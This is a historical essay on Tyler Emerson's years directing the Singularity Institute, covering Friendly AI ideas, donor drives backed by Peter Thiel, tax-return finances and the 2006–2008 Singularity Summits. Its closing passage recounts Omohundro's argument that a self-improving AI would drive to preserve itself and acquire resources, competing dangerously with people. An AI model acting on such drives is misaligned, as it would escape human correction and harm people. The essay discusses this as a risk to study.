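# Tyler Emerson at the Singularity Institute and the founding of the Singularity Summit

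## The institute Emerson was hired to run, and how he explained its purpose

Tyler Emerson was executive director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence from March 2004 to early 2009. The institute was a small US nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. While he was director, it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor and began the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference on AI and future technology.

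Three people founded the institute in July 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old writer on AI; Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur; and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology that Issa Rice began, dates the incorporation to 27 July. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, gives 22 July and leaves out Sabine Atkins. Rice's date is better because it is based on the institute's own "about" page.

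On the institute's tax return for 2000, the founders gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." Nearly everything Emerson later had to explain to donors and sceptics is in that sentence.

### Singularity, intelligence explosion, Friendly AI

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined the singularity as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence", and the institute still used almost the same words in 2004. In this sense, the singularity is an event that particular people bring about. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had introduced the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a looser meaning, a coming period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life. People easily confused the two senses.

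By the institute's definition, AI was one of several possible routes to a singularity, along with brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering, and scanning a brain and running it as software. The institute chose AI because it seemed easiest to start on, a small group could make more difference there, and the institute's best guess was that AI would arrive before brain-computer interfaces.

The choice was momentous because of self-improvement. Yudkowsky planned a "seed AI", a program capable enough to redesign itself. Each new version would be better at redesigning itself than the last. If each round makes the next one easier, ability could climb very far in a short time, which is called the intelligence explosion. People might then have little chance to correct the first system's goals.

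Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work from 2001, he stressed that an AI would have no complex tendencies except those its programmers painstakingly put there. It would have no arrogance, competitiveness or empathy of its own, so nobody could count on it to be kind unless its programmers had made it so.

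Yudkowsky was less worried at first. Timelines dates his change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Building a superintelligence as soon as possible makes sense if a smarter mind is bound to be a morally better one. Otherwise, speed alone has no value, because hurrying to build an indifferent superintelligence would only hasten disaster.

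The institute turned towards managing risk gradually, though. Its mission included the word "Friendly" from the start, and it was still launching projects to build AI in 2001, including Flare, a programming language for writing a seed AI. It shelved Flare within a year or so. The original mission sentence stayed on its tax returns through 2006.

### An organisation looking for a director

In its first years, the institute was in practice Yudkowsky and some supporters on the internet. Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it could now take tax-deductible gifts. In a later appeal, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, he asked readers to help fund his own post and signed himself "(Still a) Research Fellow".

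On 30 April 2003 he posted an update to SL4, the mailing list where the institute's followers talked. According to Timelines' summary, he wrote that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book on rationality. An executive director joined about ten months later.

Emerson came from the Institute for Accelerating Change, which organised the Accelerating Change Conference at Stanford University, with 24 speakers, including Kurzweil. In September 2003 he offered SL4 readers $50 off tickets in *The World's First Singularity Conference* (Emerson, 2003). The press release he pasted in describes him as vice president of the organiser, a Los Angeles educational nonprofit under the futurist John Smart. Nanotechnology Now's *Emerging Community Asks Big Questions About Accelerating Change* (2003) is another copy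 of the release, so it adds no independent support. However, the 2005 Wikipedia text also states that Emerson helped Smart organise the event.

Little else is known about his earlier work. No record of a career before September 2003 has come to light, and Timelines' list of unfinished tasks still includes the question "who is Tyler Emerson?" When the institute hired him, he had just helped put on a futurist conference at Stanford, and many of its speakers were people the institute would want to know.

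Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, dated the announcement of his appointment to 4 March 2004. The Wikipedia text gives 11 March, but Emerson was writing only ten weeks after the event. The bulletin described him as responsible for "guiding the Institute", with a focus on nonprofit management, marketing, "relationship fundraising", leadership and planning. He was to build "a larger and more cohesive community" with the resources to develop Friendly AI. His job did not include research, which stayed with Yudkowsky.

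The same bulletin, from May 2004, shows how small the operation was. Emerson was the institute's second full-time employee, by Yudkowsky's count. Volunteers did much of the remaining work and met every Sunday at 7 pm Eastern time in an online chat room. Emerson thanked nine of them by name for two months' work, and singled out Christian Rovner for making progress in each of eight weeks. One of the nine, Michael Anissimov, had become part-time advocacy director on 7 April after two years as a volunteer. His job was to speak at conferences, approach other communities and write for a wider audience.

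The AI project's stated aim was to build "the world's first artificial general intelligence", meaning an AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks. According to the bulletin, the theoretical framework for the seed AI was close to completion, but "a great deal of work" remained on the theory of Friendliness. The institute would not begin the project until that theory was ready. Its policy was to start no project with a major potential for existential risk (the risk of destroying humanity or its future) until someone had proved that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. In the meantime, it was recruiting a development team, which had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

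It is hard to judge the phrase "close to completion", because outsiders had no way to check it. The bulletin described the framework as much more comprehensive than Yudkowsky's paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, but more than a year later that paper was still the most detailed public version of the theory. The policy of waiting, by contrast, was a public commitment, and it became Emerson's best evidence when a critic pressed him two years afterwards.

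### "3 Laws Unsafe"

Emerson's first public campaign used the Hollywood film *I, Robot*, which Twentieth Century Fox was to release on 16 July 2004. The film took its title from Isaac Asimov's book of stories. Asimov's robots obey Three Laws. They must not harm a human or let one come to harm, they must obey humans unless that breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that breaks either of the others. Asimov got most of his plots from the ways these laws fail, but many people half-remember them as a sensible plan for safe machines. The bulletin asked for volunteers to design a website, write for it and raise its search ranking before the film came out.

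Emerson (2004) launched the site with a post to SL4, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, the day before the film's premiere. The site was to have articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list. He called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people", but described the constraints it portrayed as an "extremely dangerous and excessively lacking" approach to moral AI. He wrote that the institute would instead create a mind "humane in nature".

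The contrast is between constraining a mind that doesn't care about people and building one that does. Constraints work only for the cases their designer thought of, and a mind much cleverer than the designer will find others. In his announcement, Emerson gives none of this reasoning, but asserts that the Laws are dangerous and refers readers to the site for the rest.

The campaign did reach people. Boing Boing (2004), a popular group blog, printed Emerson's note on the day of the premiere. tyleremerson and Carr's *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, opens with nearly the same words, followed by a reader's review of the film. The 2005 Wikipedia text calls the site a success and cites the Slashdot post as evidence, but Emerson had submitted that item himself. The post has 639 comments, though a thread about a new Will Smith film would have drawn many anyway.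 The two links show that Emerson could get a small nonprofit onto two large websites on the right day, but not that anyone changed their mind about AI.

### Why hasten something you fear?

Emerson's SL4 posts, at least those that turn up, are announcements of a conference, an appointment, a bulletin and a campaign. The best source for an argument in his own words is a comment thread under *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a spring 2006 post on Fight Aging!, a blog about extending healthy life. The post publicised the first Summit, which Emerson was about to moderate with Thiel, and quoted the organisers' description of the singularity as an epoch "neither utopian or dystopian".

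On 6 April a reader, Kip Werking, objected that the singularity would almost certainly be either good or disastrous, and that the institute's people seemed far too confident it would be good. Anissimov was baffled by this because, he said, everyone he knew there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster and spent much of their time arguing that things were more likely to go wrong than right.

This gave Werking a better objection than his first. He asked why the institute would spend so much energy hastening the event if disaster was the more likely outcome. He saw one possible answer, that a careful group should get there before a careless one. But he thought it was at best unclear whether hastening or postponing the event was wiser, while the institute seemed "convinced, or obsessed" with making it happen.

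Emerson called that absurd. He replied that the intent was to find out whether Friendly AI was a viable way to ensure an acceptable intelligence explosion, and to create it only if the research showed that it predictably was. He said optimism about the singularity was "foreign as all hell to me".

Werking then quoted passages from the institute's website. One page, on why the singularity was "worth doing", gave the institute's mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity" in order to hasten its benefits to humanity. He pointed out that none of the passages put conditions on hastening the singularity or showed any reticence about it. He wrote that he might have the wrong impression, but that if so, it was not entirely his fault.

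Emerson accepted that the pages had misled Werking. He said that some of the site was four or five years out of date and suggested reading "Friendly AI" wherever "singularity" appeared. He was not confident that the explosion would go well or that it would go badly, though he leaned towards badly. "I dislike this answer," he added. He wanted money and exceptional people for the problem, since he thought that somebody would probably achieve recursive self-improvement some day whatever the institute did.

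Emerson's reply rebuts the charge of optimism. The condition he gave wasn't new, since the bulletin he sent out in May 2004 already included the policy of requiring proof before construction. The earlier wording was, if anything, stricter, using "proven" where the reply used "predictably viable".

Emerson's excuse about old web pages is only partly convincing. The same 2004 bulletin includes a question-and-answer item stating that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence." The text may well have come from an older page, but Emerson mailed it to supporters less than two years before he told Werking that such language was outdated. The mission sentence on the tax returns also put no condition on building an AI. According to Timelines' record of those returns, a condition first appeared in 2013, when the sentence was changed to say MIRI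 would build one "as necessary". Werking had read the institute's publications correctly, but he could not see how its staff now thought.

He answered once more, on 10 April, and Emerson closed the thread three days later with a friendly line of thanks. Several questions remained unanswered, including how much confidence "predictably viable" would require. Werking had asked this but never got a figure or even a rough standard. The omission matters because a group that will build a superintelligence only when it is sure enough has explained very little if it doesn't say how sure it needs to be.

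Werking also argued that one person's effort was too small to matter, like a single vote in a presidential election. This argument is weak, and Emerson lost little by ignoring it. Elections have millions of voters, but hardly anyone was working on Friendly AI in 2006, so one more capable person might have changed the field noticeably.

The question that most needed an answer was why not try to delay the singularity, "even for a day". Emerson's premise that someone will get there eventually is a reason to prepare, but not to hurry, and since preparation takes time, it seems to favour delay. He did not argue that an organisation with a handful of staff could not slow anybody down, nor did he take up Werking's argument about careful and careless groups. The organisation later took Werking's side on delay. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky called in March 2023 for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium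 on large AI training runs, and MIRI set out in 2024 to persuade the major powers to halt frontier AI development.

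## Raising money and moving to the Bay Area

Emerson took over an institute with very little money. His first bulletin listed the gifts received in March and April 2004: $7,000 from Edwin Evans, $1,200 from Mikko Rauhala and two of $200. Five people had also pledged a total of $280 a month, more than half of it from Jason Joachim. If the pledges were paid in both months, the institute took in about $9,200, and Evans gave three-quarters of it.

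In the bulletin, the institute argued for donating on the grounds that intelligence determines how well people solve problems, so a safe way of increasing it would make every humanitarian problem easier to solve, including Alzheimer's disease and AIDS. It called this a "rare opportunity for rational philanthropy". But the benefit would be enormous only if the institute succeeded, and readers in 2004 had almost no evidence for judging its chances. Donations at the time paid for some of Yudkowsky's working hours.

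Emerson was open about that. The same bulletin carried an appeal for money to pay Yudkowsky "a subsistence salary" while he worked on the theory of Friendly AI, through a drive called the "Challenge Grant Challenge". In a matching drive like this one, large donors promise to add a dollar for every dollar that other people give, up to a limit. Small donors know that a $50 gift brings in $100, and the large donors get some evidence that other people care about the cause. Emerson wanted $10,000 in matching pledges before he opened the drive, which would then run for 90 days and raise $20,000 if other donors gave the full $10,000. Joachim had pledged the first $2,000. Timelines has no entry for how the drive ended.

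### The move

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005, according to Timelines. Timelines takes the date from the institute's news page and gives no reason for the move.

The institute had little to move. The previous spring's bulletin listed three staff, and the volunteers met online. The institute's ties to Atlanta were its incorporation under Georgia law and a local telephone number. The number Emerson gave for himself in 2004 had a Missouri area code, so his job isn't evidence that he ever lived in Atlanta. Yudkowsky was certainly in the Bay Area by 2011, when he remarked on how expensive the area was in a comment under Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), a draft study of the institute's tax returns.

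In the same discussion, readers argued about whether the location was worth the cost. One suspected that the institute would never have won Thiel's support while based in Atlanta, and pointed to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which moved from Florida to San Francisco and within a year or two was getting gifts of millions of dollars. Another replied that Thiel knew how to use the internet and could afford to fly, and gave the example of Facebook, which had supposedly stayed in Massachusetts until 2011. Facebook in fact moved to Palo Alto in 2004, the year Thiel invested in it, so if anything the example supports the first reader's argument.

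Still, neither reader had inside knowledge of the institute's move. Thiel began matching donations about ten months later, which is consistent with the move having helped, but Emerson had already helped run a conference at Stanford in 2003, when the institute had no address in California. The move probably made it easier to meet donors and speakers, but it is unclear whether it was necessary.

### Two challenges backed by Thiel

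Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and been its chief executive, agreed to match donations up to $100,000. The challenge ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. According to Timelines, other donors gave the full amount, which with Thiel's share would make $200,000, ten times what the 2004 drive could have raised. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors on 13 February, six days before the challenge closed.

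The evidence for this gift comes from the institute. Timelines relies on the institute's web pages, and Reinhart asked the institute for the 2006 figure because he did not find it in the returns. There is little reason to doubt the institute's account, since Thiel could easily have contradicted a false public claim that used his name.

In May 2007 the institute announced a second challenge, for $400,000. According to his own statement, Thiel had pledged $200,000 of this, and another $50,000 if donors matched half of the challenge in the first 45 days. Emerson again wrote to a popular blog, and Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* printed his note, which described the challenge as "backed by" Thiel. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* called it "funded by" Thiel, although in the announcement it quotes, the institute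 thanks "matching fund donors" in the plural.

He seems to have paid less. In the finished version of his study, *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), Reinhart lists three large gifts that made up most of the institute's donations in 2007:

| Donor | Gift in 2007 | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | $125,000 | 39% |
| Robert F. Zahra Jr | $123,000 | 38% |
| Brian Cartmell | $75,000 | 23% |
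| Total | $323,000 | 100% |

The $200,000 was a pledge and the $125,000 was a payment. A matching donor pays only as other people give, so the two figures don't conflict. If Thiel was to cover half of the $400,000 challenge and paid in proportion, his $125,000 would mean that it raised about $250,000 in total. People who had followed the drive later remembered the result differently. One thought it had not got halfway by the deadline, and another put it at about $270,000, which fits Thiel's payment better.

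This inference could be wrong, since Thiel may have paid some of the money in 2008 or given some of the $125,000 outside the challenge. If it is right, the match was real, and Thiel appears to have held back $75,000 because too few others gave. People often suspect that the large donor in a matching drive will give the full sum regardless, in which case small donations bring in no extra money.

### What the tax returns show

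US nonprofits report their finances each year on Form 990, or on the shorter Form 990-EZ if they are small. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of these returns, has extracted figures only from 2010 onwards but includes earlier returns as documents. Reinhart went through the returns for 2002 to 2009 by hand.

The institute filed the short tax form for 2004, which was then open only to organisations with receipts under $100,000, so its income that year was below that limit. It filed the full form for 2005, 2006 and 2007. It returned to the short form for 2008, but the tax authority had by then raised the limit to $1 million, so the change isn't evidence that its income collapsed.

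Balances show the change more clearly:

| Date | Balance |
|---|---|
| End of 2004 | $32,446 |
| Start of 2006 | $95,105 |
| 9 January 2008 | $568,842 |
| End of 2009 | about $169,600 |
| End of 2010 | $439,831 |

The first two figures are from Reinhart, the third is from a draft budget, and the last two follow from ProPublica's data for 2010. The second figure is uncertain because the amounts in the 2005 return imply that the institute started 2006 with $165,284, which is $70,179 more than the 2006 return shows. Reinhart thought the institute had left most of its programme spending out of the 2005 balance. He concluded that no money was missing, since the later returns add up.

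Over the next two years, to the end of 2007, the institute's balance rose by about $474,000. That was nearly as much as the $523,000 it received from the first Thiel challenge and the three big gifts of 2007, so it must have paid for most of its work out of other income.

Total officer pay also jumped in 2006, the year donations began rising sharply, then fell steadily while donations kept growing. Until 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants, and from 2006 it reported all pay to its key officers as salary. According to Reinhart, the institute stated in its returns that no public funds went into Yudkowsky's grants because he was also an officer. This seems to conflict with the 2004 appeal, in which the institute asked the public for money for this purpose, unless "public funds" meant government money.

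The institute's 2009 return lists Yudkowsky's pay as $95,550, but he explained that the payroll company had counted his January 2010 pay in the wrong year. Thirteen payments of $7,350 make exactly $95,550, which supports his explanation and implies a normal salary of $88,200. According to Reinhart's draft, Yudkowsky got a 20% raise in 2008, so he earned about $74,000 in 2007. Three years after Emerson collected donations for a subsistence salary, the institute was paying its researcher a professional salary, though Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have made a fair amount more as a software developer in private industry.

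### A large reserve, and then a deficit

The draft budget of 9 January 2008 totalled about $391,000: $188,000 for research, $75,000 for outreach, $78,000 for administration and $49,800 for operations. At that rate, the balance of $568,842 would have lasted about seventeen and a half months without further income. This was a comfortable position for a charity that had closed 2004 with $32,446.

Reinhart found that the institute ran a surplus in every year he studied except 2008, and he took the 2008 deficit to be the institute spending its savings from 2007. The size of that deficit can only be estimated. The institute's balance fell by about $399,000 between January 2008 and the end of 2009. Theft, which the institute reported in 2009, accounts for $118,803 of the fall and leaves about $280,000. Without the theft, 2009 would have ended in surplus, so the 2008 deficit must have been at least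 about $280,000, provided the draft budget counted money in the same way as the returns. On these figures, the institute used up about half of its reserve in 2008, Emerson's last full year.

The institute also seems to have spent well over its draft plan in 2008. Gifts and conference income in 2009 came to roughly $627,000, and the institute must have spent most of that, given its year-end balance. Reinhart judged that 2008 had been more expensive, which puts that year's spending above $500,000. One likely reason is that the draft left out much of the cost of the Singularity Summit, since the $75,000 it set aside for all outreach was less than the 2007 conference alone had cost.

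The institute could reasonably spend down its savings, since donors had given the money for work and an institute that thought the problem urgent would have had trouble justifying accumulating cash. But the spending left it with less in reserve. Reinhart calculated that the balance left after 2009 would not cover another year at the current rate of spending, and he advised the institute to build up a year's reserve and consider moving somewhere cheaper.

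### Relying on a few people

The January 2008 draft described the institute as almost wholly supported by individuals. It set out plans to raise money from foundations and companies, and to recruit members who would pay between $20 and $1,000. The models for the membership scheme included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with many small donors.

In 2011 the institute still lacked a broad donor base. Reinhart had expected to find many small donations from futurism enthusiasts, and admitted that he "must have been out to lunch". He found that Thiel and a few others supplied most of the revenue, and warned in his draft that losing any major donor would force the institute to cut services. He saw the donor base improving and expected the 2010 return to show further improvement.

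The institute had depended heavily on one donor even before Thiel, however. Evans's $7,000 was a larger share of the money in spring 2004 than Thiel's $125,000 was of the three big gifts in 2007. Under Emerson, the institute went from relying on one donor who gave thousands of dollars to relying on three who gave tens or hundreds of thousands, which was only slightly safer.

Small gifts also mattered for the institute's legal status. To remain a public charity, a US nonprofit must normally get at least a third of its support from the general public, and only a limited part of each large donor's gifts counts towards that third. A charity with one very generous backer can therefore fall short unless many other people give too. By the winter of 2010–11 the institute was telling supporters that it was short on this measure. A matching challenge helps because it gives small donors a reason to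 give when a large gift comes in.

Some of the early supporters went on to give far more than their first gifts. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Evans and the Thiel Foundation among the donors who have each given at least $500,000. Emerson's job had included "relationship fundraising", a phrase that fits a donor like Evans, although most of Evans's giving must have come after Emerson left.

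### Who won Thiel's support?

In spring 2006 the blogger at Fight Aging! gave Emerson much of the credit for the institute's progress since he took over. It had gone from a "force-of-will personal venture" to a professional advocacy group, the post argued, "culminating in acquiring Peter Thiel as an advisor and patron". The blogger thought Thiel's name would carry great weight with other rich people, who respected his judgment as an investor.

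Emerson wrote in to object that readers might think he was solely responsible for Thiel's involvement. He said Thiel had joined in "in part" because he admired what the institute was trying to do, and Yudkowsky's work above all.

Emerson was denying sole credit, and "in part" means he may still have done a good deal. He also had a professional reason to point readers towards Yudkowsky, whose research he was asking donors to fund. But a fundraiser who had landed his biggest donor single-handed would be unlikely to go out of his way to correct a friendly blogger, so the correction deserves some weight.

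Thiel's statement for the 2007 challenge fits Emerson's version. Thiel called the ideas of a singularity and Friendly AI "powerful, but more importantly, relevant now", and said he supported the institute for its "unique contributions" to them. He did not mention how well anyone ran it, but that omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fundraising appeal would be an odd place to praise the fundraiser.

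The two sides could also have met through many other people. The institute shared major donors, volunteers and supporters with the Methuselah Foundation, a charity for longevity research, and Fight Aging! noted in 2007 that important members of the two groups had known one another for years.

Emerson has a stronger claim to credit for making the gift a matching one. He had been trying to set up a matching drive since his first months in the job, and the December 2005 challenge was the same idea with a limit ten times as high. Because Thiel gave his $100,000 as a match, the institute had a reason to ask other donors for another $100,000, which it raised.

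Thiel's interest in the institute did not depend on Emerson. According to Timelines, Thiel and later his foundation remained important funders until 2015, six years after Emerson left.

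## Founding and running the Singularity Summit, 2006 to 2008

According to Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011), the institute wanted the money from the first Thiel challenge partly for a conference at Stanford. The conference, the first Singularity Summit, took place in May 2006. Two more followed while Emerson was director.

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 May | 8–9 September | 25 October |
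| Venue | Stanford Memorial Auditorium | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | Montgomery Theater, San Jose |
| Price | Free | $50 | Paid, amount unknown |
| Attendance | 1,300 to 1,800 | 600 to 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost | About $110,000 | $101,577, perhaps more | Unknown |

### A free day at Stanford

A month before the first Summit, Yudkowsky (2006) sent the press release to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, an interdisciplinary degree programme about people and computers, was the host. The six co-sponsors were the institute, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the design studio MINE, and a student group, the Stanford Transhumanist Association. Thiel and Emerson were to moderate.

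Having a university as host made it easier to present the singularity as an open question. Todd Davies, the programme's associate director, said in the release that some people worked to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous, and he promised a public discussion among "a range of thinkers". The institute could hardly have claimed such neutrality, since it existed to build an AI. Free admission probably helped too, because people who wouldn't pay to hear futurists might still attend out of curiosity.

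Emerson publicised the day in his usual way, with a note to a popular blog, this time Boing Boing. His list of speakers in *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006) starts with Kurzweil, who gave the keynote. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risk, and Yudkowsky about how to shape an intelligence explosion to benefit humanity.

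It is unclear how many people came. *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), an online events listing, listed about 1,800 seats. One of the posts in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* reported more than 1,800 seats filled and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. The post's writer was Kurzweil's publicist, according to *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a post by an audience member. Wikipedia gives 1,300 without a source. Both figures could be right if the publicist was counting reservations, since people who reserve a free seat often don't turn up.

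The San Francisco Chronicle ran a preview, and the Center for Genetics and Society reposted its opening. Yudkowsky told the paper that the singularity could be "very, very good if we get it right" and very bad otherwise. Bloggers covered the event live, but Fight Aging! complained afterwards that mainstream reporters apparently hadn't finished writing up their notes.

### Inviting people who disagreed

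The programme included two well-known sceptics. One was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, who spoke straight after Kurzweil. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who also spoke, recalled in *Short attention span theater* (2006) that Hofstadter used his own cartoons to refute Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload human intelligence to computers.

But Hofstadter took the subject seriously. He said that the idea, "even if it seems wild", raised profound questions, and that it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to try to work out what was coming. Emerson quoted the passage in the press release for the following year's Summit, where it helped the institute more than praise from a believer would have.

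Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, took part from Maine as a life-size 3D image. He objected to people who want to live forever, and said we should aim to live instead. He also said people were less happy than 50 years earlier. A live-blogger quoted by Fight Aging! called the first remark "a remarkably shallow platitude", because a person can do both, and thought the second confused correlation with causation. The blogger was right that a fall in happiness alongside technical progress doesn't show that progress caused it, but McKibben had a point if he meant only that more technology doesn't reliably make people happier.

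The audience also included skeptics. Another blogger in the same roundup noted with some dismay that the speakers with "the most reactionary views" got the loudest applause.

According to *Is the singularity near?*, Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. It rated Kurzweil as perhaps the most rigorous speaker apart from Sebastian Thrun, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, but found little "science" in the ideas so far. LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, found the speakers isolated from one another and without a shared vocabulary, and recommended setting up an organisation for marketing, outreach and policy. Marketing and outreach had already been part of Emerson's job for two years.

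Thrun talked mostly about Stanley, the driverless car with which his team had won a $2 million desert race, and said little about the singularity. Robin Hanson, an economist who was due to speak at the 2009 Summit, later criticised the event in *Singularity PR Dupes?* for borrowing credibility from respected speakers. Thrun's talk fits that criticism, because a working driverless car showed that AI was advancing but was very little evidence of whether a machine could redesign itself into a superintelligence.

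### Fifty dollars for two days

The institute organised the second Summit itself, with Emerson as chair. Emerson (2007) explained in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that a conference like this would normally cost hundreds of dollars and that he had kept the price at $50 to bring in a large number of people. The ticket included a reserved seat for both days, two lunches and a reception. Thiel was master of ceremonies and gave a launch party for perhaps 100 people at his San Francisco home, according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*.

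The speakers included Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Kurzweil joined by video link. More of the speakers were working AI researchers than at Stanford, where Thrun had been almost the only one.

Estimates of the attendance again differ widely. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, written for Reason magazine, put it at about 600. On the eve of the event, Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle that more than 700 people were expected. The highest figure comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who spoke at the event and advised the institute. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, counted about 1,000 people, including some from more than 40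 media outlets.

In *SIAI*, Reinhart found that the institute had reported a cost of $101,577 for the 2007 Summit. If 600 people each paid $50, tickets brought in $30,000, about 30% of that. The institute would then have spent about $169 per attendee, and donors would have covered the $119 not paid for by the ticket.

The real share was probably higher. A commenter on Yudkowsky's blog post announcing the next Summit, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), put the 2007 ticket sales at $50,000. That is the price of 1,000 tickets, which matches Omohundro's count, and it would be 49% of the reported cost. The commenter also said that the Stanford event cost $110,000, all paid by the institute and sponsors, and was sure that the 2007 event had cost more. If so, the reported $101,577 is incomplete. On any of these figures, ticket sales covered at most half the cost of the 2007 event.

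Reinhart also wrote, incorrectly, that the Summit was free until 2008. Emerson was selling $50 tickets in August 2007, and by Reinhart's reading of the tax returns, the institute earned income from the Summit from 2007 onwards. The mistake may come from Yudkowsky's post, which warned readers that registration "costs actual money this year", suggesting that it had previously been free.

The low price helped attract attention. The Associated Press' *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007) described hundreds of Silicon Valley "techies and scientists" at the event. Abate interviewed Emerson, who admitted that computer scientists had badly underestimated the complexity of human intelligence. But he cited search engines, video-game characters and chess computers as narrow kinds of AI that people already took for granted, and said Google was, to a certain extent, "a limited artificial intelligence".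 This was a sensible way to talk to newspaper readers who had heard too many promises about AI. The part of the article that survives in a chess blog's copy doesn't mention the danger that the institute was worried about.

### A smaller hall in San Jose

According to Yudkowsky, the first two Summits had attracted media attention but had not succeeded at fundraising, so Emerson and his colleagues were "trying it a little differently". They chose a small theatre for 2008. Klein (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, gave a limit of 500 places, and The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reported that they sold out. Neither the announcement nor the press release gives the ticket price. Emerson had made registration another matching challenge, in which donors including Thiel agreed to add two dollars for every dollar of fees, so the institute would receive three dollars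 for each dollar a visitor paid.

The 2008 summit went back to a single day, with many short talks. *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, a release that Fox (2008) sent to SL4, advertised 21 speakers, with keynotes by Kurzweil and Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer. Not all of them seem to have spoken, since MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists no 2008 talks by Yudkowsky or by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

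The organisers also included journalists in the programme. Bob Pisani of the financial news network CNBC interviewed Vinge on stage, and Glenn Zorpette, executive editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, moderated a debate. Vinge stood by his old forecast of a singularity by 2030, "barring major human disasters".

Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, came away convinced that a business plan that ignored the singularity would soon look incompetent. He described the spontaneous applause for a video shown by Cynthia Breazeal of MIT, in which a robot called Leonardo acted on what people believed, even when it could tell they were mistaken. Wood was impressed that a robot could do this at all. A writer for the website Singularity Hub, whose summary The Daily Grail reprinted, was comparing the robot with a person and found the day's demonstrations of machine emotion and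 social ability "downright pitiful".

### Is progress speeding up?

At both of the later Summits, there was disagreement about whether technological progress is accelerating, as Kurzweil's case for the singularity requires. In 2007 Norvig doubted that this was generally true. Bailey reported that Norvig pointed out that the world economy had grown by a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century, and that life expectancy had not been accelerating either.

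Kurzweil replied that his claim was mainly about information technology, and that economic statistics miss how much better products have become. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far more powerful iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. This is a fair answer on economic growth, since a price index can easily understate such an improvement, but it doesn't address life expectancy.

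The science journalist John Horgan raised the same objection in San Jose. He listed areas where progress had been flat, including nuclear fusion, gene therapy, the treatment of mental illness and the "war on cancer". He also accused the singularity's advocates of using rhetoric better suited to religion than science. According to Wood, Kurzweil agreed that not every technology grows exponentially, but said that those that become information sciences do, and that medicine was becoming one.

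This reply depends on knowing when a field has become an information science, which is hard to tell. If the sign is exponential growth, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. But Kurzweil did make a testable prediction at Stanford in 2006, when he said that within 15 years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year. Nothing like that had happened by 2021.

Norvig's and Horgan's figures do little to weaken the institute's own case, which relied on the intelligence explosion, if Yudkowsky was right in his 2007 talk. He separated that idea, which he traced to the mathematician I. J. Good, from Kurzweil's accelerating change and from Vinge's event horizon, a point past which we can't predict the future because minds smarter than ours will be shaping it. He said that the three ideas support each other but don't require each other. A single self-improving program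 could in principle take off even in a world where the economy grows at 1.6% a year. But Kurzweil gave keynotes at the Summit in 2006 and 2008, so the sceptics naturally focused their criticism on him.

Omohundro's 2007 talk was closer to the institute's real worry. He argued that a self-improving AI would act like a perfectly rational economic agent and would therefore have four drives: to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources and to be creative. It would seek more resources even if nobody programmed it to be greedy, because they are useful for almost any goal. Such an AI could compete dangerously with people. His remedy was to teach AIs our highest values, such as love and compassion, but it did not include a method for doing so.

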